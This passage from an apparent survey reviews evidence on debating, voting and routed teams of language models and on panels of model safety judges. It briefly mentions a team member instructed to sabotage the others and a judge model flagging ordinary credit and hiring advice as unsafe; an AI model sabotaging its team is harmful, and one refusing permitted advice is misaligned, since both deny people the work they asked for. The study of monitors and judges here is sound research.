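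The November audit includes the paper that introduced Heter-MAD. Debates in that paper averaged 5.8 points below a single pass and 7.3 below repeated sampling, and they beat repeated sampling in only 19% of comparisons. These averages cover the paper's debates overall, so they don't show how much mixing models contributes. But if ordinary debate is that far behind, mixing models could improve it substantially and it could still lose to a vote.

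In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared mixed teams of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with teams of three copies of one model. They used three kinds of debate. In the standard kind, members share their answers and revise them. In the adversarial kind, one member has to argue against another. In the third, members use different methods of reasoning, such as writing a program or working step by step.

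| Debate | Worst team of copies | Mixed team | Best team of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Adversarial, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Different methods, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Standard, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Different methods, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The mixed team beat the best team of copies in only one row out of six and tied in another, but it was usually much closer to the best team than to the worst. Someone who doesn't know which model suits a task would lose little by mixing them and would avoid a very bad choice.

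Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a model had given the right answer, but it was not selected as the final answer.

Wynn and colleagues tested debate in teams whose members differ widely in ability. They formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate. They ran seven mixed teams on three tests, and debate lowered the score in 15 of the 21 comparisons. The largest loss was 12 points, on MMLU, for a team of one Llama and two Mistrals.

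The team with one of each model gained the most from debate, also on MMLU, where its score rose 5.6 points, from 57.8% to 63.4%. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Mixed teams outscored their best member after debate in only one of 21 results. In that case, two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Llama scored 94.6% on GSM8K, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4o-mini alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

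Mistral was an obvious handicap to these teams, since it answered only about a third of the MMLU questions correctly. The experiment is good evidence against adding a weak model to a debate, but it doesn't properly test combining equally strong models.

### The same models, debating or voting

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most direct test of debate in mixed teams. They built 80 teams of three different models from a pool of 19 small open-weight models. Each team debated for three rounds, giving nine answers in total. The same three models also gave three independent answers each, and a vote decided the result. Both methods used nine answers from the same models, so only the discussion differed.

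Over four tests, debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61) is small, but a repeat with different questions gave nearly the same figure. Debate won only 83 of the 320 comparisons, though many of the others were ties. Five-member teams drawn from four different models did about as well by debating as by voting. In the study, copies of the same model used 3.4 times as many tokens when debating as when voting.

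Ferreira and colleagues find that models sometimes correct one another. Members changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. If about 80% of the opening answers were right, as when the models worked alone, those rates imply a conformity threshold near 88%, high enough for debate to help most of these members. Mixed teams also overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. Mixing appears to make discussion more productive, but more independent answers from the same models corrected at least as many mistakes.

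Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with opening answers alone to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds added nothing.

In 19 cases, a debate between weak or middling models scored at least 10 points more than the best of them alone. Voting gained even more in those cases, with an average of 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate. However, the best model answered only once, so this comparison doesn't show whether nine answers from that model would have done as well.

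The study also found that a debate's transcript can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. The transcript grows every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. When the window is full, the model returns an empty answer, which counts as wrong. In some debates between seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, more than 90% of the final answers were empty. Across the study's debates between copies, this fault accounted for almost all of the 1.8 points by which debate appeared to trail repeated sampling. It may also have distorted older experiments in which debate did badly with long-winded models.

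Assigning personalities to copies of one model worked less well than mixing models. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, three nearly identical personas lowered debate accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three tests, and three very different ones lowered it by somewhat less. In Begin and colleagues' test, by contrast, different roles made errors less alike without lowering accuracy. The difference may be due to Ferreira and colleagues' use of extreme personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

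### Why teams don't defer to their best member

If the strongest member of a team is usually right, the others could adopt its answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Teams of four models discussed each problem freely for four rounds and then voted. The researchers chose teams whose members differed in accuracy, using models that ranged from old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

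On five benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member in relative terms, so a team whose best member scored 80% would score between about 47% and 75%. The teams fell short even when the prompt named the member with the most expertise on the problem. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is.

In another experiment, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one member of each team received the experts' reasoning. Telling the team who that member was helped only modestly. The transcripts show the other members settling on positions between the informed member's view and their own. For example, if the informed member ranks an item first and the other three rank it ninth, averaging puts it seventh. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams compromised more.

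Compromise is sensible when nobody knows who is right and the members' errors go in different directions, as with the numerical estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged. It also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the team. But it fails when one member knows the answer. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable contributes to this failure, which would make it a fault of current training rather than of teams in general.

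### Debates that did better

Some experiments favour debate. In *M3MAD-Bench*, the standard debate beat a vote over five answers with four of the five text models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Each debate used three copies of the model for two rounds, or six calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula makes those calls equivalent to nine single answers if the model writes half of the tokens in an ordinary call, while the vote used only five. On questions about images, a debate between copies that used different methods of reasoning beat one direct answer from the same model by up to 6 points.

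Training can make a larger difference. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on disagreements among its own solutions. The model first solved a mathematics problem several times. It then received two of these solutions, often with different answers, and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. This targets the ability to judge arguments on their merits, which the urn model leaves out.

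The researchers then had five copies debate for one round on four mathematics tests. With ordinary training, debate lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.2% in the opening vote to 53.6%. With the new training, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. The other two models they trained also gained more from debate with the new training.

The same trained Qwen3-8B did better than the debate when it voted over more answers, averaging 65.0% with 32 answers per question on three of the tests and four on the other. This vote probably used more computation than the debate, so the result doesn't prove that debate was the worse choice, but it does show that a five-answer vote is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues explain that gains peak early because each further round adds less benefit, while the members' answers grow more alike, which makes a vote over them less useful.

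The best result for mixed debates comes from assigning models to roles that suit them. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral. Before each debate, every model drafts a contribution for every role, and all the models score the drafts. The model with the best draft for a role gets that role, so the assignments can change from one question to the next.

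| Who fills the roles | Adversarial debate | Debate with different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in every role, the best team of copies | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Random assignments, three tries | 50.7–55.6% | 53.6–60.3% |
| Best draft gets the role | 59.2% | 66.3% |

On the 448 questions of GPQA, the graduate-level science test, choosing the right model for each role beat the best team of copies of one model by 4.9 and 7.4 points, while mixing models at random gave no consistent gain. The advantage may come partly from extra computation. With three models and three roles, the selection step alone produces nine drafts and 27 scores, and the published comparison doesn't include a vote over a similar number of answers. The method also resembles routing, since it judges which model is strongest on each question before the debate begins.

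### Convergence over long conversations

A mixed team can also lose its variety over a long conversation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three models talk without a set topic for 200 to 1,000 rounds. The models kept introducing new words, but the range of meanings narrowed. Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range.

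Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including mixing models from different families, and none reliably restored variety. A single model responding to its own earlier text lost variety in a similar way, so pressure from other members can't be the only cause. The experiment is weak evidence about a three-round debate on a set question, but it gives reason to doubt that mixing models would keep a long discussion varied.

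### Teams whose members hold different facts

In all the debates so far, except for a few of Pappu and colleagues' tasks, every member saw the same question and evidence. Discussion can help more when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists study such cases with hidden-profile tasks, in which the shared facts favour a wrong choice and the right one becomes clear only when members reveal what they alone know.

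*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it, but there is also a driveway. All four agents know these facts, which make North Hill look worst.

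Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, so a vote without discussion would fail however many members took part.

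Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups went from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, and people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%.

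Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment shows that such discussions can fail when the evidence is split among the models. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates, and each copy held two private facts. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote over 30 independent answers, which used about the same compute. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and one copy with all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five copies mentioned both their private facts in only 6% of cases. When all five had picked the misleading candidate, each copy changed its answer only 4.4% of the time.

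More recent models can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported a similar test in which groups of four chose between two options, with 400 runs per model. For most models, the majority chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose correctly in about 85% of runs. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

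Anthropic found that more capable models did better when facts were split among agents, whereas Li, Naito and Shirado found no reliable link between performance on this task and a model's size or its accuracy when working alone. Anthropic's newer result suggests that the loss from splitting facts may shrink as models improve, though even Mythos 5 scored about 15 points lower when the facts were split among four agents.

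Each of Anthropic's groups consisted of copies of one model, so the test doesn't show whether mixing models would help. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of two Claude 3.5 Haikus and two GPT-4o-minis, as well as teams of copies, on a hidden-profile task about electing a student president. The teams consistently did worse than a single agent that had all the information. Both of those models are old and small, and nobody in these studies tried a mixed group of models as capable as Mythos 5. A builder who can put all the facts into one prompt has little reason to wait for such a test. It would matter more where the facts have to stay separate, for example because they are confidential or there are too many for one model to read.

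## Reports from systems in use

Several products combine models from different companies. Reports on them cover newer models and longer tasks than most of the experiments do, but the sellers chose the tasks, the examples and the systems used for comparison. The most detailed report is Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), on Fugu, which the Tokyo company released in June 2026. Fugu is a coordinator, a language model trained to pass work to other companies' models, though it looks like a single model to its users. Its pool includes Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

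### How the coordinators work

Fugu grew out of two research systems, Trinity and the Conductor. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, used a coordinator with only 0.6 billion parameters. On each turn, it picks one of seven models and gives it a role:

- A thinker plans, divides the problem into parts or criticises the work so far.
- A worker carries out a step, such as a calculation or a piece of code.
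- A verifier checks the solution and either accepts it or asks for a revision.

The process ends when a verifier accepts the solution, or after five turns. The coordinator never has to solve the problem itself, so Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 of its parameters. They ran many slightly altered versions of the coordinator on practice tasks and averaged the most successful ones to get the next version.

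Trinity beat every single model on four tests, even when the single models could write about 20,000 tokens instead of 4,000, or revise their answers over five turns. This comparison comes closer to equal compute than product reports usually do. But a higher token limit helps only a model that would otherwise reach the lower one, and Xu and colleagues set reasoning effort to the minimum, which may have held back models that do best with long reasoning.

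*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinating model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, that writes plans of up to five steps. For each step, it describes a subtask, assigns it to a model, and lists the earlier results that model may read. For one programming problem, it assigned one model to devise an efficient method and another to turn the method into code.

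Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without prescribing how to reach them. A plan earns 0 if the software can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if it leads to the right answer. The Conductor writes several plans for each problem, and training makes it more likely to write plans like those that score above the group's average. After training on 960 problems, the Conductor had learned to ask for outlines first and to have one model check another's work.

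The basic version of Fugu is a router that builds on Trinity but drops the roles. To train it, Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on tasks with known answers. It then turned each model's average success, r, into a target probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where a smaller τ favors the best model more strongly. With τ = 0.3, models that succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time get targets of 67%, 24% and 9%. Further training on whole programming jobs taught Fugu to switch models partway through a job.

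Fugu Ultra, the slower and more expensive version, writes plans the way the Conductor does. Each model sees another's work only if the plan allows it. Sakana AI added this separation because without it the other models followed the approach of whichever model acted first, much as participants in a debate tend to converge.

### Fugu's scores

Sakana AI compared both versions with three models from the pool. The last column gives Fugu Ultra's gain over the best of those three.

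| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Ultra's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | +2.4 |
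| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | +0.2 |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | +2.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | +1.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | −1.0 |
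| MRCR v2 (finding facts in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | −1.2 |

Fugu Ultra won on seven tests, tied on one and lost on three. The table below averages the scores to show how much of Fugu Ultra's lead a simpler method could match. The middle column uses the highest-scoring single model on each test, and the Conductor's row covers the seven tests that Nielsen and colleagues used.

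| Coordinator | Best single model for everything | Best single model for each test | Coordinator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 74.8 (GPT-5) | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| Fugu | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) | 72.8 | 71.9 |
| Fugu Ultra | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) | 72.8 | 74.4 |

About 60% of Fugu Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5 could come from knowing which model suits which kind of task, which Lee's fixed routing table also supplied. The remaining 1.5 points of the lead are Fugu Ultra's average gain over the best member. The basic version scores below the middle column, mainly because of its results on MRCR v2 and SWE-Bench Pro. It scored ten points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, although it could have sent every task to Opus.

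Differences in testing could account for much of a 1.5-point gain, because Sakana AI took most of the rivals' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. For LiveCodeBench it used figures from another company, Vals AI. It tested Fugu with software it had modified to stop valid programs from failing. In April, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announced a trial version and reported the same score for Fugu Ultra as in June, 93.2, but gave 90.3 for Gemini 3.1 and 92.4 for the older Opus 4.6. Fugu Ultra's lead over Claude was 0.8 points in April and 4.7 in June. Claude is unlikely to have become worse at programming between versions, so most of the June lead probably comes from a change in the testing or the questions.

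Figures from outside sources can also favor the rivals. Gemini 3.1's score on SWE-Bench Pro was 48.4 in April and 54.2 in June, when Sakana AI used the developer's own figure. LiveCodeBench Pro is probably the cleanest comparison in the June table, because Sakana AI ran all the rivals itself. Fugu Ultra beat GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points on that benchmark.

Sakana AI set every model to its highest reasoning effort but did not match them on token use or cost. A Fugu Ultra plan can call five models, while each rival worked alone. The benchmark results therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have matched Fugu Ultra with as many calls.

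Sakana AI also compared Fugu Ultra with two stronger Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not in the pool because they were not publicly available. The company used the higher score when both models had one, and described Fugu Ultra as "shoulder-to-shoulder" with them. It reports that both versions of Fugu beat them on GPQA-Diamond. If the scores are comparable, a team can sometimes match a model stronger than any of its members, as some pairs of forecasting models did. That is useful to a customer who can't get the stronger model, but the comparison doesn't measure the team's gain over its best member.

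### Longer jobs and users' reports

Sakana AI's results on longer tasks are mixed. In one task, each system made 123 attempts to improve the training program of a small language model. Over three repetitions, the final error averaged 0.9774 for Fugu Ultra and 0.9781 for the best single model, a gap smaller than the variation between repetitions. In another task, the systems wrote programs to work out the reading order of scattered characters in 25 old Japanese letters. Fugu Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1 and the best single model's scored 0.642, but the basic Fugu's scored 0.473.

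The record of one Terminal-Bench task shows how different models can help each other. GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages and got a response when it tested the server. Opus 4.8 reviewed the work and found that the response had come from a leftover process rather than the new server. GPT-5.5 then used the review to finish the job. This resembles the relay in Hong and Page's simulation, but one success can't rule out that a second copy of GPT-5.5 might have caught the mistake too.

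Early users were less impressed than the benchmarks would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reactions from the first days after launch. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick called Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow" and found its results fine but worse than Fable's. Several developers praised its code reviews, which some rated about equal to those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. One user had it build a copy of a simple video game. This took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, compared with 79 minutes and $37.85 for Opus 4.8, but the user preferred the Opus version. Using a team is therefore not always more expensive, though these are single trials by people with different tastes.

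According to The Decoder, version 1.1 of Fugu Ultra gained up to 7.9 points over the first version, and Sakana AI says it needs about two weeks to add a new leading model to the pool. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) followed in September, with a cheaper version that draws on more open-weight models. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* describes a version for computer security that succeeded on 86.9% of the CyberGym benchmark, comparable to specialised single models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. That comparison doesn't establish that Fugu-Cyber beats the best model in its own pool.

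### Will combinations always win?

In June 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Trask made a much broader claim in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*. Trask argues that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when someone combines the models with suitable weights. Combining models therefore almost always improves accuracy, even when the models are separately trained versions of the same one. If a company releases a stronger model, others can add it to their combination and retake the lead. Trask also reports personal experiments in which a combination outscored the leading models on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

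The result that prompted the essay came from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service. Its Fusion product sends a question to several models, each of which can search the web. A judge model lists where their answers agree, where they conflict and which points appear in only one, and a final model call writes the answer. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas) reports tests of Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with about 39 grading criteria each. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every team.

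| Models | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |

The mixed pair of Opus and GPT-5.5 beat its best member by 7.6 points. But merging two answers from Opus alone raised its score by 6.7 points, and replacing one of them with an answer from GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 more. Most of the improvement thus came from making extra calls and merging the results, as Thomas partly acknowledges and as the Self-MoA experiments would lead one to expect. Even the 2.1 points may not come from mixing, because Thomas did not test two answers from GPT-5.5, which was slightly better than Opus alone. Nor did Thomas pair Fable with itself, so the top score can't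 show that Fable needed a partner from another company. (Fable's filters also blocked seven of the tasks, so its results cover only 93.)

Thomas suggests that Opus alone might have scored higher if it had been allowed more web searches and other tool calls. If each model in a team had its own limit, a pair could do about twice as much research as a single model, and the extra calls would be especially useful on this test. Fusion also takes two to three times as long as an ordinary model call.

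There is a better commercial case for the team of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi and DeepSeek, which scored within a point of Fable at half the cost. Roth predicts, from an efficient-market argument, that competition will remove such bargains. But this team also relied on Opus to write its answers, and three runs of DeepSeek, which scored 60.3% alone, might have matched the team.

Merging answers can also discard what a different model contributes. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that merging several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model.

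A weaker form of Trask's claim is true by definition. The best possible combination never does worse than its best member, because a combination can copy that member every time, as a weighted vote can. But it may only tie with that member, and it then costs more if it still calls the other models.

In practice, combinations can also do worse than their best single model, as many of Kim's three-model votes did. Fugu Ultra lost to GPT-5.5 on two tests and to Gemini on one, although its pool contained both models and Sakana AI had trained it to choose among them.

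Trask's prediction about companies is weaker still. The essay counts Opus combined with itself among the successes, but Anthropic can combine copies of its own models without a network of rivals. It can also combine models it hasn't released, which outsiders can't use.

### Forty-five copies looking for security flaws

A team can also gain by dividing a job, which takes coordination but not different models. Anthropic tested this by having 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The copies had the same instructions and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code.

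| Method | Findings | Tokens | Findings per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents look three times as efficient as the independent agents in large part because they were free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of their findings came from code outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token.

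The coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, of which 12 were also on the coordinated group's list. Running the independent agents as well therefore added only nine flaws, although Anthropic calls the two methods complementary.

Every agent was a copy of one model, so the experiment measures coordination and can't show what mixing models would add. The copies did develop some variety by building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. In other Anthropic tests, copies often made similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

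Agents based on different models might search more widely, but only if the other models were nearly as capable as the best one. A coordinated group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview group.

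## Panels of models judging safety questions

Researchers have no test for whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, whereas programmers can often confirm a reported security flaw by running the software. Researchers therefore have to compare model judges with people, who also disagree with one another. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked 34 crowdworkers to mark posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even the most consistent sets of annotations averaged only 0.62. A model whose answers differ from such labels may be wrong, or its answers may match those of a reasonable minority.

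Harmful cases are also rare, unlike wrong answers on an exam. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of such a post, and a judge wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000. A million views would then include 1,000 harmful ones and produce 999 false alarms, so about half of the judge's flags would be wrong even if it missed nothing. A judge that never flagged anything would still be 99.9% accurate.

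The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Pinterest uses these labels only to measure the problem, so a false alarm distorts a statistic but doesn't remove anyone's post. Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, because these distort the estimate most when violations are rare. The designers of the MLCommons panel worried more about harmful replies that pass as safe, so a voting rule that suits one project may be wrong for the other.

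### One panel, three voting rules

Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each misses 20% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The panel could flag a reply when any judge flags it, when at least two do, or only when all three do. Under the first rule, a harmful reply gets through only if all three judges miss it, so the panel misses 0.2³, or 0.8%, of harmful replies. It wrongly flags a harmless reply if even one judge does, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

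The table applies each rule to 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and adds a better single judge for comparison.

| Method | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member of the panel | 20% | 5% | 20 | 495 |
| Any flag | 0.8% | 14.3% | 1 | 1,412 |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% | 10 | 72 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% | 49 | 1 |
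| Better single judge | 8% | 5% | 8 | 495 |

The majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than each of its members. Compared with the better single judge, it misses 2.4 more harmful replies on average but raises 423 fewer false alarms, so a company should prefer the single judge to the majority only if it considers one miss worse than about 176 false alarms. Such a company would do better still with the any-flag rule, which beats the single judge once a miss is worse than about 127 false alarms. If errors are independent, one of the panel's rules therefore always beats this single judge.

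Now suppose that half of each judge's misses are on replies that all three miss. These make up 10% of the harmful replies, and no voting rule can catch them. The any-flag rule now misses 10.1%, because the judges' other misses occasionally coincide too. Its false-alarm rate is still 14.3%, so it is worse than the better single judge on both measures. The majority rule's miss rate rises only to 13.1%, and its false-alarm rate stays at 0.7%. It remains the better choice unless one miss is worse than about 83 false alarms.

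The any-flag rule loses the most because its whole advantage comes from one judge noticing what the others overlook. A single judge is also somewhat flexible, because a company can ask it for a risk score and choose the score at which a reply counts as harmful.

### How far judges agree

Because harmful responses are rare, two judges can agree on nearly all responses and still often disagree about which ones are harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a check in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o judged the same 250 responses to harmful requests. One flagged 21 and the other 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the responses. Two judges who flagged that many at random would agree on 85.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives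 (95.2 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3), or 0.67. The counts imply that both judges flagged 14 responses and only one judge flagged another 12. A panel that counted a response as harmful if either judge flagged it would therefore report 26, almost twice as many as the 14 reported by a panel that required both to agree.

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges from different model families on 356 English answers written by GPT-4o-mini, asking among other things whether each answer was safe. The test had no correct labels, so it measures agreement, not accuracy.

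| Subject of the answers | Answers | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, crime and similar harms | 56 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Advice in regulated fields and automated decisions | 300 | 74% | −0.04 |

The second group includes answers that predict a person's credit score or assess a job applicant. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, but the other judges mostly accepted them. One dissenting judge is enough to produce figures like these. If five judges always agreed and a sixth always opposed them, 10 of the 15 pairs would agree, or 67%.

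A majority vote would overrule Haiku nearly every time, while an any-flag rule would nearly always adopt its verdict. Neither rule cancels out random errors, because the judges apply different definitions of "safe". The people who write the policy would have to settle the definition first.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each judge's verdict stayed the same when they translated or reworded an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, called one answer safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer in the second group the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its consistent verdicts didn't help tell the answers apart. It was also judging its own writing, and judges may favour text like their own.

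### How good a single judge can be

A single model's safety judgments may already be close to those of human reviewers. Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 responses without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on whether a response gave harmful help. Kappa was 0.92 for English responses and just above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed Chinese-English responses.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) compared 37 general-purpose models as judges. The test had 534 items in eight sets, covering harmful behaviour, illegal activity, malicious code, successful attacks on a model's safeguards and other subjects. One person labelled all the items. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of harmful items it catches.

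That leaves little room for a panel to improve, but the test was easier than real monitoring because about half the items were bad. A judge with 4% misses and 4% false alarms would have an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced set. If only 1 reply in 100 were harmful, the same judge would raise about four false alarms for every harmful reply it caught, and its F1 would drop to about 0.32. A panel that reduced false alarms could be valuable when harmful replies are that rare, even if it did not improve the score on the balanced set.

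On average, models trained specifically to filter harmful content did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size. Biskupski and Kleber also had six models review their own first verdicts and correct any mistakes. This made nearly all the results worse, though GPT-4o lost only 0.01. Biskupski and Kleber did not test a panel of different models.

### Several opinions from one model

*DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) compared four ways of judging replies for psychosocial harm, such as privacy violations, manipulation and psychological harm. It used 200 harmful and 200 safe replies, labeled by humans, for each kind of harm. In the first method, a single judge scored each reply once. In voting, the same model judged each reply ten or more times. In correction, a second agent saw the first agent's score and reasons before giving its own score, and the final score was a weighted average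 of the two. In debate, one agent argued that the reply was risky, another argued that it was not, and a judge decided.

Luo and Laban tested every method separately with a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus, so each team used a single model in all its roles. The error rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall (the share of harmful replies caught), averaged over the three models.

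| Method | Privacy: misses | Privacy: false alarms | Psychological harm: misses | Psychological harm: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 25% | 13% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Vote of ten | 22% | 14% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Second agent corrects | 13% | 16% | 1% | 47% |
| Debate | 2% | 51% | 1% | 80% |

Ten votes changed little, presumably because repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes. Using 20 or 40 votes made no consistent difference either. Debate caught nearly every privacy violation but flagged half of the harmless replies, so it worked like a stricter threshold.

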